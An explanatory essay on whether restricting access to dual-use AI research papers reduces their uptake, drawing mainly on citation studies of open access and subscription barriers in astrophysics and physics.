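# Does restricting access to dual-use AI papers reduce their uptake? Evidence from astrophysics and other fields

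## What would it mean to restrict a dual-use AI paper, and how would we know it worked?

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Biologists and computer-security researchers have handled such results for decades, and AI researchers increasingly have to. Before publishing them, a team must decide who may read the work, when, and in how much detail. A restriction is any limit on who can read a result or when they can read it.

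Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues had to decide whether to restrict a paper that appeared in *Science* in October 2025. In computer-based studies, they had found that AI protein-design tools could rework toxins such as ricin so that DNA-synthesis companies' screening systems no longer caught them. The companies needed this information, but it could also help someone trying to make a toxin. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some urged full transparency so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) had pointed to the same conflict in the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. Under one of the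 declaration's principles, it is prudent to restrict access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, but under another, AI research should stay open to everyone.

### Five forms of restriction

Release usually involves several decisions, which Whittlestone and Ovadya break down into what a team releases, when, and to whom. Most proposed or existing restrictions take one of five forms.

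The most familiar restriction is the paywall, which limits the full text to people who have paid or whose institutions have. Publishers use paywalls to earn money, and any effect on misuse is a by-product. AI researchers dislike them, and Whittlestone and Ovadya take the backlash against the closed-access journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a sign of how strong the field's norm of openness is.

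Under vetted access, someone checks readers before they receive the restricted material. Horvitz's team settled on this approach. Researchers who want the team's sensitive data and methods apply to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to working software. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for the tools themselves, with access tiered by each tool's level of risk.

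Removing details keeps the paper public but leaves out what a reader would need to repeat the work. Horvitz's team tried this before it turned to vetting. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent replication by the wrong people.

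The fourth form of restriction is delay. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generation system, but released only a smaller version with the paper, citing possible malicious use; it released the full model eight months later (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Papers can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to misuse. Google DeepMind embargoed certain papers for six months to keep its competitive edge, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

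The last option is non-publication. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) chose it in December 2026, when they withheld their methods for finding weaknesses in internet cryptography. The decision reflected the particular results more than a general policy, since Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described other attacks that July, none of which affected a system in production.

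Of the five, price is the one that hardly anyone would use to restrict a hazardous AI paper, because most AI papers are free. Machine-learning researchers routinely self-archive, posting free copies of their own work, usually on the preprint server arXiv. Leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, also post their proceedings free. Open access, where anyone can read the full text online for free, is the norm in the field.

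The subscription barrier still deserves attention because researchers have measured its effects far better than those of the other four. Publishers have put up and taken down subscription barriers around thousands of papers, so statisticians can compare papers with and without them. Vetted access to a paper in a leading journal began only in 2025, as far as Microsoft knows, and unpublished results leave almost nothing to measure.

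### The steps from paper to use

Uptake is the use of a result by others, whether they read it, cite it, build on it or apply it without citing it. It takes several steps, and each requires something different of the reader.

| Step | What the reader needs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the result exists | An abstract, a talk, a news story | Almost none |
| Obtaining the text | A free copy, a subscription or a helpful colleague | Downloads, where the host counts them |
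| Understanding it | Training in the field | None |
| Having the means to use it | Code, data, a trained model, computing power, perhaps a laboratory | Sometimes a request for code or data |
| Using it | A purpose, and enough return on the effort | A product, a patent or an attack, if anyone traces it to the paper |
| Citing it | A publication of one's own | A citation |

Whittlestone and Ovadya describe much the same hurdles. They say the likelihood of harm from a published capability depends on whether malicious people notice it, what skills and resources they need to deploy it, and whether they gain enough from it to keep using it.

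Different forms of restriction affect different steps. Price makes the text harder to obtain. Removing details mainly limits whether readers have the means to use the result. The scheme that Horvitz's team built does the same in practice, because any reader of *Science* can see the paper but only approved applicants receive the sensitive data and code. Non-publication makes it harder to learn that the result exists, unless the team announces the result and withholds only the method. Delay postpones whichever step it affects. Evidence about a subscription barrier therefore concerns only one step, and applying it to the others requires an argument.

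Readers who have a paper's text may still be unable to reproduce its results. Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce published AI studies and succeeded with 86% of those whose authors shared both code and data, but only 33% of those whose authors shared data alone. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to estimate how much of the field's work others can repeat. The rates come from very few papers, 6 of 7 and 5 of 15, and authors who share code may also write clearer papers. In a larger effort, which Coakley and colleagues also cite, Raff rewrote algorithms from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers. Skilled readers can evidently reproduce much of the work without the authors' code, so removing it would give them more work but not stop them. It would be a greater obstacle to readers who could not have written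 the program themselves.

Restricting the means would also go against a trend toward openness in AI research. Coakley and colleagues examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

### What a citation count can miss

Most studies of restriction measure citations, because databases record them in bulk. A citation records only the last step in the table, and only for people who publish. Citation counts therefore miss a fraudster who reads a paper on voice cloning and runs the code to steal money, an engineer who builds the method into a product, and a nurse who changes a routine after reading a trial. They can also overstate uptake, since an author can cite a paper based on its abstract without using anything in it.

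This matters because people who cite papers are probably harder to shut out than people who don't. Most papers, and so most citations, are written by insiders, meaning readers who can already get the literature through an employer, university or colleague. Outsiders have no such route and depend on what is freely available.

Citation counts can entirely miss the effect of a restriction. Suppose 900 insiders and 100 outsiders would read a paper if it were free. One in ten insiders goes on to cite it, and the outsiders never publish anything, so the paper collects 90 citations. Now suppose the paper is put behind a barrier that stops all the outsiders but none of the insiders. The outsiders no longer read it, but it still collects 90 citations, and an analyst with only the citation database would report that the barrier had no effect.

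Even insiders would find it hard to isolate the effect of a restriction. The obvious method is to compare restricted papers with freely available ones, but a confound, meaning another difference between the two groups, could produce the result by itself. Teams hold back the results that alarm them most, and alarming results attract attention however they are released. If restricted papers were widely cited, the restriction might have failed, or the papers might just have been striking.

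A natural experiment offers a way around this problem. Someone makes a change for other reasons, and researchers can compare similar cases with and without it, as when the *Astrophysical Journal* put its online articles behind a subscription barrier in 1998. Because authors had no say in the change, the papers being compared differ much less in quality and appeal. The citation record still omits the fraudster and the nurse.

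### What machine-learning researchers would share

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the kind of people who would have to apply a restriction. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent rated how openly three aspects of research, drawn at random from seven, should be shared, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time").

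Support was stronger for sharing descriptions of the methods and results than for sharing code, training data or the trained model. The high-level description of the methods averaged 4.81, the results 4.63 and the detailed description of the methods 4.52. Code averaged 3.74, training data 3.54 and the trained model 3.46. While 84% of respondents said researchers must always describe their methods in outline, only 22% said they must always share the trained model. Support for sharing the model averaged 4.04 among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 3.16 among those who took it in North America, though these groups had only 45 and 34 people.

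The same survey covered pre-publication review, which Zhang and colleagues defined as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. About 59% of respondents agreed that machine-learning institutions should practise it, and 33% disagreed. A team can hold this discussion and still release everything, so review alone does not restrict a paper. Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to favour review but no less supportive of sharing.

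These numbers need some care because the sharing questions concerned research in general. The 84% who would always describe their methods were not answering about dangerous work such as a recipe for a toxin. Academics were also over-represented, making up 80% of respondents but 68% of a sample of non-respondents. The survey is seven years old, and practice has since become more open in some ways and more restrictive in others. More authors share code, but in 2020 NeurIPS began to require statements of societal impact and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after review by ethics advisers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) went further and recommended that reviewers tighten the requirements for publication in proportion to a paper's risk.

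Still, if these researchers withheld anything, it would be the model, the data and the code, not the text. A subscription barrier restricts access to the text but not to the other three.

### Futile, or aimed at other readers?

If citations do not change after access to a paper is restricted, one explanation is that restriction is futile because capable readers get the paper anyway, through a library, an employer or a friend, and the people it does stop could not have done much with it. Critics have long made this complaint about AI. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that when OpenAI held back GPT-2, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. They add another reason for scepticism, which is that if the motive is strong enough, another group will develop the same thing and release it. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite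 a similar argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her argument is about doing research, however, and does not settle what to publish afterwards.

The rival reading is that restriction works because the dangerous readers are outsiders who could follow a published method but not devise one, and who have no library account and no colleague to ask. Researchers get the paper anyway, so on this view a flat citation count is a good sign. It means the restriction stopped outsiders without disturbing researchers' work. Whittlestone and Ovadya also give a reason why a leaky or temporary restriction might be worth having, which is that a delay can leave time to build defences, as is common practice in computer security. By that standard, a restriction can succeed even if everyone reads the paper in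 the end.

Both interpretations fit the same citation data, so more data of the same kind will not decide between them. They differ on whether a barrier reduces reading and use among outsiders, and on whether the people most likely to do harm with an AI paper are outsiders. Testing the first point requires measures other than citations. On the second, people who work for a well-funded laboratory or a government would have the same access as other insiders.

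## Why did freely posted papers seem to be cited twice as often?

The first studies of access and citations found that papers anyone could read free were cited much more often. Lawrence (2001), in *Online or Invisible?*, counted citations to 119,924 conference papers in computer science and related fields, excluding self-citations. Papers that were free on the web averaged 7.03 citations and the rest averaged 2.74, a ratio of 2.6. That figure probably understates the gap, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and are less likely to be online. When Lawrence compared papers from the same year, the ratio averaged 4.5. When he compared papers from the same conference and year, the free ones had 336% more citations on average, but 158% more at the median conference.

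Lawrence admitted that these numbers could not show the cause. Free papers might be easier to find and read, or authors might put their better papers online. He leaned towards the first explanation because he assumed that papers from one conference are of similar quality. This is a strong assumption, since even papers at a selective conference vary widely in how often they are cited. *Nature* nevertheless ran a shorter version under the title *Free online availability substantially increases a paper's impact*, which states the first explanation as fact.

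In physics the gap looked at least as large. Harnad and Brody (2004), in *Comparing the Impact of Open Access (OA) vs. Non-OA Articles*, compared articles from the same subscription journals that did and did not have a free copy self-archived by their authors. The free articles received 2.5 to 5.8 times as many citations. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist and a leading advocate of self-archiving, had no doubt that free access caused the difference. He and Brody argued that researchers need access to a paper before they can cite it, so a free copy adds readers whose institutions could not afford the journal, and some of them will cite it. If they were right, a subscription barrier would reduce uptake even among people who write papers, and the loss would be visible in citation counts.

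Astronomers found the same pattern in their own journals. *Demographic and Citation Trends in Astrophysical Journal papers and Preprints* (Schwarz and Kennicutt, 2004) found that papers from 1999 received 2.05 times as many citations if they had been posted on arXiv. *The Rise and Citation Impact of astro-ph in Major Journals* (Metcalfe, 2005) compared 13 journals and again found a typical ratio of about two, but the ratio reached five for astronomy papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and *Solar Physics* showed no advantage. The correlation has lasted. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of preprinting in computing, cites evidence that journal articles first shared as preprints tend to receive more citations.

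### Three explanations

Michael Kurtz and his colleagues at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics were well placed to investigate because they ran the Astrophysics Data System, a NASA-funded digital library with nearly complete citation records for the main astronomy journals. In *The Effect of Use and Access on Citations*, Kurtz, Eichhorn and colleagues (2005) separated three possible causes of the citation advantage, which is the higher citation count of freely available papers, whatever the reason. More than one cause could contribute.

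| Explanation | Why posted papers collect more citations | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Nobody has to pay, so more people read the paper and some of them cite it | Citations to old papers rise when those papers become free |
| Early access | The free copy appears months before the journal version, so people start citing it sooner | New papers collect citations earlier, and old papers gain nothing |
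| Quality bias | Authors post the papers that would have drawn more citations anyway | Posted papers dominate the most-cited list by more than their average lead would predict |

Only the first explanation implies that charging for a paper reduces its citations. If the second is right, citations depend on when people can read a paper, not on what they pay. If the third is right, papers kept off arXiv would have gained few, if any, extra citations from being posted.

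### Old papers that became free

In the three years to 1999, the Astrophysics Data System scanned all the back issues of the core astronomy journals and put them online free, with the journals' permission. An astronomer who wanted a paper from 1985 no longer needed a subscription or a trip to the library. Early access could not affect citations to these papers, because they had appeared long before, and quality bias could not affect them either, because the system scanned everything. Open access was the only remaining explanation, so if it produces citations by itself, citations to the old papers should have risen.

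A raw count would be misleading, because astronomers publish more papers in some years than in others. Kurtz and colleagues therefore calculated P, the probability that a given new paper cites a given older one:

P = citations from new papers to older papers ÷ (number of new papers × number of older papers)

Suppose astronomers publish 200 papers in one month, with 600 citations to the 10,000 papers that came out ten to twenty years earlier. P is 600 ÷ (200 × 10,000), or 0.0003. A few years later, astronomers publish 300 papers in a month, with 900 citations to another 10,000 papers of the same age. The number of citations has risen by half, but P is still 0.0003, so authors are no more inclined to cite old work than before. If the free scans had led them to cite old work more, the 300 papers might have contained 1,200 citations, and P would have risen to 0.0004.

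Kurtz and colleagues calculated P month by month from 1990 to 2003, using citations among the seven journals that dominate the field. P stayed essentially flat for papers between two and twenty years old, drifting slightly downward for the older ones. The curves show no change when the free scans became available.

By contrast, as arXiv grew from the mid-1990s, P rose for papers less than six months old and for those between six months and a year old, while it stayed flat for those in their second year. By the end of 2003, a paper in its second six months was being cited at the rate of a paper in its second year, as if every paper had come out five or six months earlier. This is the early-access effect, meaning the extra or earlier citations that a paper gains because it appeared sooner.

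One objection to relying on the flat line for old papers is that authors may cite about the same number of papers however many they can read. In *OA advantage = EA + AA + QB + OA + UA*, a message to an online forum, Harnad (2004) argued that free access lets authors choose their references better without making them cite more. A field's total citations could then stay level even though access affected which papers people cited. P would not show that kind of change, because it pools all the papers of a given age. It should still have shown a general shift towards old papers if their price had been limiting how often people cited them. But arXiv was making new papers easier to get during the same years, which could have hidden a small shift.

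The result may also not hold everywhere. *Usage Bibliometrics* (2011), a review by Kurtz and Johan Bollen, contrasts it with a large study by McDonald, who found that local citation rates rose with the online availability and use of journals. McDonald's finding is a correlation, and it concerns online journals in general, not just free ones.

### Which papers authors chose to post

A head start of a few months could not explain the whole gap. Schwarz and Kennicutt found that posted papers kept their lead for more than three years after publication. They also found that, over long periods, papers posted at submission were cited no more often than papers posted after acceptance, which had a shorter head start.

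To look for quality bias, Kurtz and colleagues took the 2,592 papers that the *Astrophysical Journal* published in 2003. Authors had posted 1,909 of them on arXiv but not the other 683. By August 2004, the posted papers had 2.11 times as many citations on average as the unposted ones. If free or early access explained the whole difference, the unposted papers would be an ordinary mix of good and bad work, and posting them would have multiplied each one's citations by 2.11.

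Kurtz and colleagues simulated that situation. They picked 683 of the journal's papers at random, divided their real citation counts by 2.11, ranked all the papers again and counted how many of the 683 were in the top 200. They repeated this many times. Without the reduction, unposted papers would take about 53 of the top 200 places, in line with their share of the journal. With it, the most likely number was 16. The real top 200 contained 6 unposted papers, and fewer than one simulation in a thousand gave a number that low. The real top 100 contained one unposted paper, also far fewer than the simulation predicted.

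An outstanding paper that would have collected 60 citations still has 28 after the handicap, which may be enough to keep it in the top 200. If outstanding papers had been as common among the unposted papers as among the posted ones, more unposted papers would have stayed in the top 200. Kurtz and colleagues concluded that the two groups differed from the start. This is quality bias, the tendency of better papers, or papers by better-cited authors, to be posted freely.

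They added that the test does not show why some papers were posted and others were not. Authors might hold back weak papers or promote strong ones, or the most-cited astronomers might have been the first to use arXiv. Any trait that goes with both posting and citations could help to keep unposted papers out of the top 200, even if it has nothing to do with quality. According to Schwarz and Kennicutt, authors posted 95% of cosmology papers in 2002 but only 22% of papers on the Sun and solar system, a subject with lower citation rates. Authors who posted were also younger, with a median age of 35 against 44, and citation rates fell steeply for authors over 50.

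Some evidence suggests that authors can tell which of their papers will be cited more. arXiv announces new astronomy papers in a daily list, roughly in order of submission, and some authors submit just after the daily deadline to get the top place in the next list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that papers submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline received a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after it. The early papers were cited more even than others in the same place on the list, so their position does not explain the whole difference. Authors who can pick out their stronger papers for the top of the list could also pick them out for free posting, although this does not show that they did.

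A more serious problem is that the simulation assumes posting multiplies every paper's citations by the same factor. Harnad and Hajjem (2007), in *The Open Access Citation Advantage*, objected that better papers may benefit more from being free. Extra readers might bring many citations to an excellent paper and none to a poor one. Free access could then fill the top 200 with posted papers even if authors chose at random which papers to post. The simulation rules out a uniform benefit from access, but not one that is larger for better papers.

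Harnad and Hajjem tried to separate the two effects by looking at institutions that required their researchers to self-archive. If the advantage came only from authors' choices, it should have been smaller at these institutions, but it was larger. Self-archived papers from these institutions had 34% more citations than non-archived papers in the same journals, compared with 17% more for papers that authors elsewhere had posted voluntarily. These were preliminary results from a handful of institutions and had not yet been peer reviewed. Many researchers also ignored the requirement, so those who complied were still partly selecting themselves.

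### Similar results from other data

Two further studies support Kurtz's findings, though not equally well. *Effect of E-printing on Citation Rates in Astronomy and Physics* (Henneken, Kurtz and colleagues, 2006) examined the 100 most-cited papers each year in several journals. In most of the astronomy journals, authors had posted more than 90% of these papers on arXiv, and in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* nearly all of them. Henneken and colleagues concluded that the best astronomy papers appear on arXiv first. However, the study came from the same group as Kurtz's earlier work and used the same database, and finding that most highly cited papers were posted does not show whether posting increased their citations.

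Another of their results is harder to explain by selection. Unposted papers from the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1997–99 followed the same citation pattern as the journal's papers from 1985–87, before arXiv existed. If authors had been posting their best work, the unposted papers should have been cited less than the earlier ones, which included both good and bad work. A general rise in citations between the two periods could have offset this difference, but Henneken and colleagues did not test for one.

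The stronger support comes from Henk Moed of Leiden University, who worked independently and in another field. Moed (2006), *The effect of "Open Access" upon citation impact*, compared posted and unposted papers in 24 journals of condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Posted papers were cited roughly 2.3 times as often as unposted ones in the first three years after publication, and roughly 1.9 times as often in years four to six. Moed reported these differences as 80% and 64% of the average of the two groups' citation rates. A head start would produce a gap that narrows with age. On average, the arXiv copy appeared about six months before the journal version, and when Moed shifted the citation curve for posted papers by six months, it roughly matched the curve for unposted papers over the first two years.

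To look for quality bias, he then ranked authors by how often others cited their unposted papers, so that any benefit from arXiv could not inflate the ranking. Well-cited authors were evidently more likely to post. In *Physical Review B*, the largest journal in the sample, the top quarter of authors accounted for 36% of the author names on posted papers and 27% of those on unposted papers.

Finally, Moed compared each author's posted papers with the same author's unposted papers. Among authors with more than four papers in a journal, the median citation gap in years four to six was 7%, compared with 64% for the journals as a whole. In five of the six journals he studied in detail, the gap did not differ significantly from zero, and in the sixth, *Physical Review B*, it was 5%. He concluded that arXiv speeds up citation because it makes papers available earlier, not because it makes them free.

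Moed did not examine one kind of selection, whether individual authors post their better papers. If they do, even less of the remaining gap could come from free access. Some of his journal-level figures also rest on fewer than 20 authors. Elsevier, which sells journal subscriptions, paid for part of the research, although Moed stated that his funders respected his independence. A study of mathematics papers had similar results. Davis (2009) reports in *Studies on Access* that he and Fromerth found 35% more citations for posted papers and judged self-selection to be the main reason.

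### Why price made no difference to astronomers

Kurtz and colleagues were surprised to find no open-access effect, since one would expect a paper with more potential readers to get more citations. They reasoned that anyone who writes for a core astronomy journal needs both access to those journals and the means to do astronomical research, and the research costs far more than the access. An institution that can support the research can generally pay for the subscriptions too. Practically everyone in a position to cite an astronomy paper could therefore already read it without a free copy.

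On this account, citation rates stayed flat because the people who publish in astronomy already had access to the literature, so the rates don't measure how access affects outsiders. Kurtz and colleagues concluded that no significant group of astronomers publishes in the major journals but lacks sufficient access to the literature. They expected open access to have a large effect on citations only if astronomers' data were also free, so that joining the field took little more than time and ability.

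Harnad accepted much of this account, but wrote in his 2004 message that the result was probably unique to astronomers, who had effectively had full access even in the days of print. He and Hajjem later argued similarly that the physicists in Moed's study were better supplied with journals than most researchers. Moed replied that he had counted citations from the whole Web of Science, which covers thousands of journals, and not just from a small core. His result therefore extends beyond the leading journals, but not to people who never publish. Computer science, where Lawrence first found the gap, also lacks an equivalent test.

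Authors choose whether to post their papers, which complicates every comparison between posted and unposted papers. Kurtz and Henneken therefore used the *Astrophysical Journal*'s 1998 subscription barrier in *Open Access does not increase citations for research articles* (2007).

### Timing and attention

Astronomers did respond to getting papers earlier, and even Harnad and Hajjem called the early-access effect uncontested. Quality bias cannot explain the effect, because P covers every paper in the core journals, whether or not it was posted. Authors' choices about which papers to post determine which group each paper falls into, but they cannot raise the citation rate of the two groups combined. That combined rate rose for new papers as arXiv spread.

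The growth of arXiv fits the timing of the rise in early citations better than faster peer review does. Faster review could have had the same effect, because the citing papers would also come out sooner. Schwarz and Kennicutt report that the average time from submission to acceptance at the *Astrophysical Journal* fell from 177 days in 1999 to 133 in 2002, but early citations had begun to rise several years before that. The growth of arXiv also fits the size of the shift, which is about as long as the embargo that Google DeepMind has placed on some of its papers.

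Particle physicists adopted arXiv even more completely. In *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics*, Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks (2009) found that by the day a journal published them, posted papers had already collected 20% of the citations they would have two years later. Making the journal version free had no detectable effect on citations. In 2007, the *Journal of High Energy Physics* made articles from certain institutions free to read. Those articles were cited more than the rest, but articles from the same institutions had a similar lead before the change. This is weak evidence about whether free access increases citations, since nearly all of these articles were already free on arXiv.

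Researchers disagree about whether posting a paper early increases its total citations or only makes them arrive sooner. Harnad thought the gain was permanent, because early citations attract readers who then cite the paper themselves. Moed thought the citations mainly arrived sooner. The evidence from astronomy favours Moed for the field as a whole, since P did not rise for papers in their second year. An individual paper could still gain citations at another's expense.

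Insiders' citations also depend on what they happen to notice. Dietrich (2008) studied astronomy papers that reached the top three places in arXiv's daily list by chance, because their authors had submitted them long after the rush at the deadline. Excluding the most and least cited papers, these averaged 26.2 citations, against 22.0 for papers near the bottom of the list. Haque and Ginsparg, using a different method, found medians of 12 and 9. All of these papers were free on the same website on the same day. Readers only had to scroll down to see the ones at the bottom, but this small effort affected astronomers' citations years later, while free access to decades of back issues had no visible effect.

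## What happened to citations when the Astrophysical Journal put up a subscription barrier?

The *Astrophysical Journal* put its short Letters section online in July 1995 and the main journal on 1 January 1997. According to Kurtz and Henneken, anyone could read the online edition free during 1997. From 1 January 1998, only subscribers could open a new article online until it was 36 months old. Earlier articles, including those from 1997, stayed free.

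Kurtz and Henneken report that by mid-1997 astronomers were already reading the Astrophysical Journal's online edition through the Astrophysics Data System more than they read the printed journal in all the world's research libraries combined.

The barrier created a difference in access that no author had chosen, which is why *Usage Bibliometrics* later called it a "historical accident". Authors could hardly have planned around it. Schwarz and Kennicutt report that papers published in 1999 took an average of nearly a year to go from submission to publication. If the wait was similar a year earlier, most papers published in 1998 were submitted while the journal was still free.

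### Comparing the papers that authors did not post

Kurtz and Henneken sorted the journal's papers by year and by whether the authors had posted them on arXiv.

| Year of publication | Posted on arXiv | Not posted | Online access to the unposted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 965 | 1,408 | Free from the start |
| 1998 | 1,243 | 1,105 | Subscribers only for 36 months |

Anyone without a subscription could read the posted papers on arXiv, so those papers are of little use for measuring the barrier's effect. Comparing posted with unposted papers would again raise the problem that authors choose which papers to post. Kurtz and Henneken therefore compared unposted papers from 1997 with those from 1998. Because none of these papers was on arXiv, neither a choice to post nor early access could explain a difference between the two years. The main remaining difference was that readers needed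 a subscription for the 1998 papers.

The 36-month limit provided a further check. If the barrier reduced citations, the 1998 papers should have fallen behind while they were closed and then been cited at about the normal rate for their age once they opened. If the 1998 papers were simply worse, there would be no reason to expect their citation rate to recover after three years.

The citation curves for the two groups of unposted papers are nearly identical. Kurtz and Henneken found no significant difference during the first 36 months, or in total citations over any period. They concluded that free access had not increased citations in this journal, and that the citation advantage of posted papers came entirely from which papers authors posted and when.

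Everyone could read the 1997 papers for free, either on arXiv or on the journal's own site, yet the papers posted to arXiv still received about twice as many citations as the others. Free access therefore does not explain the advantage for that year's papers.

### Was the journal really free in 1997?

All of this depends on the 1997 papers having been free, but several accounts from the time suggest that they were not. An early-1997 notice, *Astrophysical Journal*, told librarians that the online edition would come bundled with the print subscription and that registration forms and site licences were available. Boyce and Dalterio had said in *Electronic publishing of scientific journals* that the Letters section would be free until the end of 1996. According to *Electronic Journals*, a guide for astronomers, only subscribers could read the journal's full text as of April 1997, nine months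 before the date Kurtz and Henneken give for the barrier.

Peter Boyce, a former executive officer of the society who advised it on electronic publishing, contradicts Kurtz and Henneken most directly. In *Library Support of Scholarly Publishing*, a message to a librarians' mailing list in August 1999, Boyce (1999) wrote that readers needed a subscription for the full text of articles published since the electronic editions began in 1995. That would include the 1997 papers, which Kurtz and Henneken say were always free.

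If Boyce is right, Kurtz and Henneken compared two groups of papers that were both behind the barrier, and the matching curves are not evidence about its effect. The comparison would also understate the effect if only some of the 1997 papers were ever free. If those were the papers from January to March, about a quarter of the year's total, the difference between the two years would be a quarter of the barrier's true effect. A barrier that cut citations by 20% would then appear to cut them by 5%.

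The accounts may be partly compatible, since the society may have asked for licences from the start of 1997 but not blocked unlicensed readers until January 1998. *American Astronomical Society (AAS)*, a report of a November 1996 meeting where the society discussed its licence, mentions a grace period in which readers could use the electronic version while their institutions processed the paperwork. Kurtz was also well placed to know, since his digital library linked readers to the journal. But a grace period in 1997 would not explain why Boyce thought the same articles needed a subscription in 1999, unless he was simplifying for the mailing list.

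Kurtz and Henneken wrote that they had demonstrated their result "conclusively", which is too strong because the dates are in doubt. Their earlier finding about scanned back issues and Moed's work in physics both support the same conclusion, and neither depends on when the barrier went up.

### How large a fall could the comparison miss?

Even if Kurtz and Henneken have the dates right, two nearly identical curves could hide a modest effect. Some papers get hundreds of citations and many get almost none, so two groups of similar papers will differ somewhat by chance. Schwarz and Kennicutt found that a handful of exceptional papers raised one group's average by nearly 20%.

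Kurtz and Henneken do not give a confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that would be reasonably compatible with their data. A rough one requires only the sizes of the two groups and an assumption about how much citations vary from paper to paper:

95% margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation ÷ mean) × √(1/1,408 + 1/1,105)

If we assume that the standard deviation of citations is 1.3 times the mean, the margin of error is 1.96 × 1.3 × 0.0402, or about 10% of the mean. The margin changes in proportion to the assumed 1.3.

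| Assumed standard deviation ÷ mean | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | ±7.9% |
| 1.3 | ±10.2% |
| 1.5 | ±11.8% |

Schwarz and Kennicutt's data suggest these assumptions are about right. They counted citations up to mid-2003 for 311 unposted papers the journal published in the second half of 1999. The papers averaged 10.0 citations, with a standard error of 0.8. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 311 gives a standard deviation of about 14, or 1.4 times the mean. With that standard deviation, the margin is about 11%.

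For papers that average ten citations each, a 10% margin is one citation per paper. The barrier could have reduced citations to the 1998 papers by nearly that much, and the curves could still have matched by chance. With a standard deviation of 1.3 times the mean, a true fall of 10% would have had only about an even chance of being statistically significant, and a true fall of 5% about one chance in six.

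The comparison is much better at ruling out large effects. If the barrier had halved citations, the drop would have been obvious. The comparison would probably also have revealed an effect as large as a recent study of the same field might suggest. Joshi and Croft (2026), in *Open Science in Astrophysics*, analysed 53,194 papers from 2021 to 2025, of which 80.5% were open access. After they adjusted for factors such as a paper's age and its number of authors and grants, open-access papers had 26% more citations than the rest. If the whole difference came from access, closing a paper would reduce its citations by about 21% (1 − 1/1.26), roughly twice the margin.

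Joshi and Croft's regression could adjust only for the differences they measured. They had no direct measure of a paper's quality or its authors' reputation, so quality bias could account for some or all of the 26%. They reject that explanation, citing Gargouri and colleagues (2010), who found a citation advantage even when institutions required authors to make their papers free. Astronomy has also changed since 1998, and a paper that is still closed when four in five are open may be unusual in other ways. The 1998 comparison is a better test of the effect of price itself, provided that the 1997 papers were free.

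### More authors were posting by 1998

Kurtz and Henneken's two groups of unposted papers were not formed in quite the same way, although they called them "a near perfect sample". Authors posted 965 of the journal's 2,373 papers (41%) in 1997 and 1,243 of 2,348 (53%) in 1998. Henneken and colleagues found that posting grew steadily in most astronomy journals, so much of this increase would probably have happened without the subscription barrier. Some authors may also have started posting because the journal was no longer free. Since fewer authors chose not to post in 1998, those who did may have differed from their 1997 counterparts.

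If authors tend to post their better papers, the increase in posting would have taken good papers out of the unposted group. At the 1998 posting rate, authors would have posted about 290 more of the 1997 papers. Suppose the 1,408 unposted papers averaged 10 citations, but those 290 averaged 13. Removing the 290 would lower the group's average to 9.2, a drop of 8%, even if nobody had lost access.

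Quality bias would therefore have exaggerated any drop in citations caused by the barrier. Since Kurtz and Henneken found no drop, this bias strengthens their case. A fall of 8% would have been harder to trust, because the change in posting could have caused it.

Schwarz and Kennicutt give another reason to expect fewer citations to the unposted papers. As more astronomers post to arXiv, their colleagues rely on it more to find new work and overlook papers that are not there. In cosmology, authors had posted 56 of the 65 papers in the 1999 sample. Those 56 averaged 22.5 citations, while the nine unposted papers averaged 2.2. Schwarz and Kennicutt expected unposted papers in other subjects to become less visible too.

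Other changes could have raised the 1998 average and hidden a real effect of the barrier. For example, if many of the people who had started posting their papers were cosmologists, the unposted group would have lost some rarely cited papers. Growth in the number of astronomy papers would also have raised the average, since there were more new papers that could cite the 1998 ones. Kurtz and Henneken do not describe any adjustment for that growth.

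Kurtz and Henneken could have used the posted papers to check for such trends. These papers were free on arXiv in both years, so the barrier could not have changed their citations. Kurtz and Henneken report that the 1998 posted papers reached their peak citation rate sooner, but they do not say how the totals compared. The check would have been imperfect, because the increase in posting also changed the mix of papers in the posted group. The most likely biases favour their conclusion, but an unrelated rise in citations could still have cancelled out a fall of a few per cent.

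### Harnad's reply

Kurtz and Henneken posted their paper on 6 September 2007, and Harnad (2007) replied the next day. He accepted the finding and said that it confirmed and strengthened their earlier work, but he objected to what people might infer from it. If every astronomer who writes papers can already read the journal, making it free cannot lead them to cite it more, so astronomy cannot show whether free access increases citations in fields where some researchers lack access.

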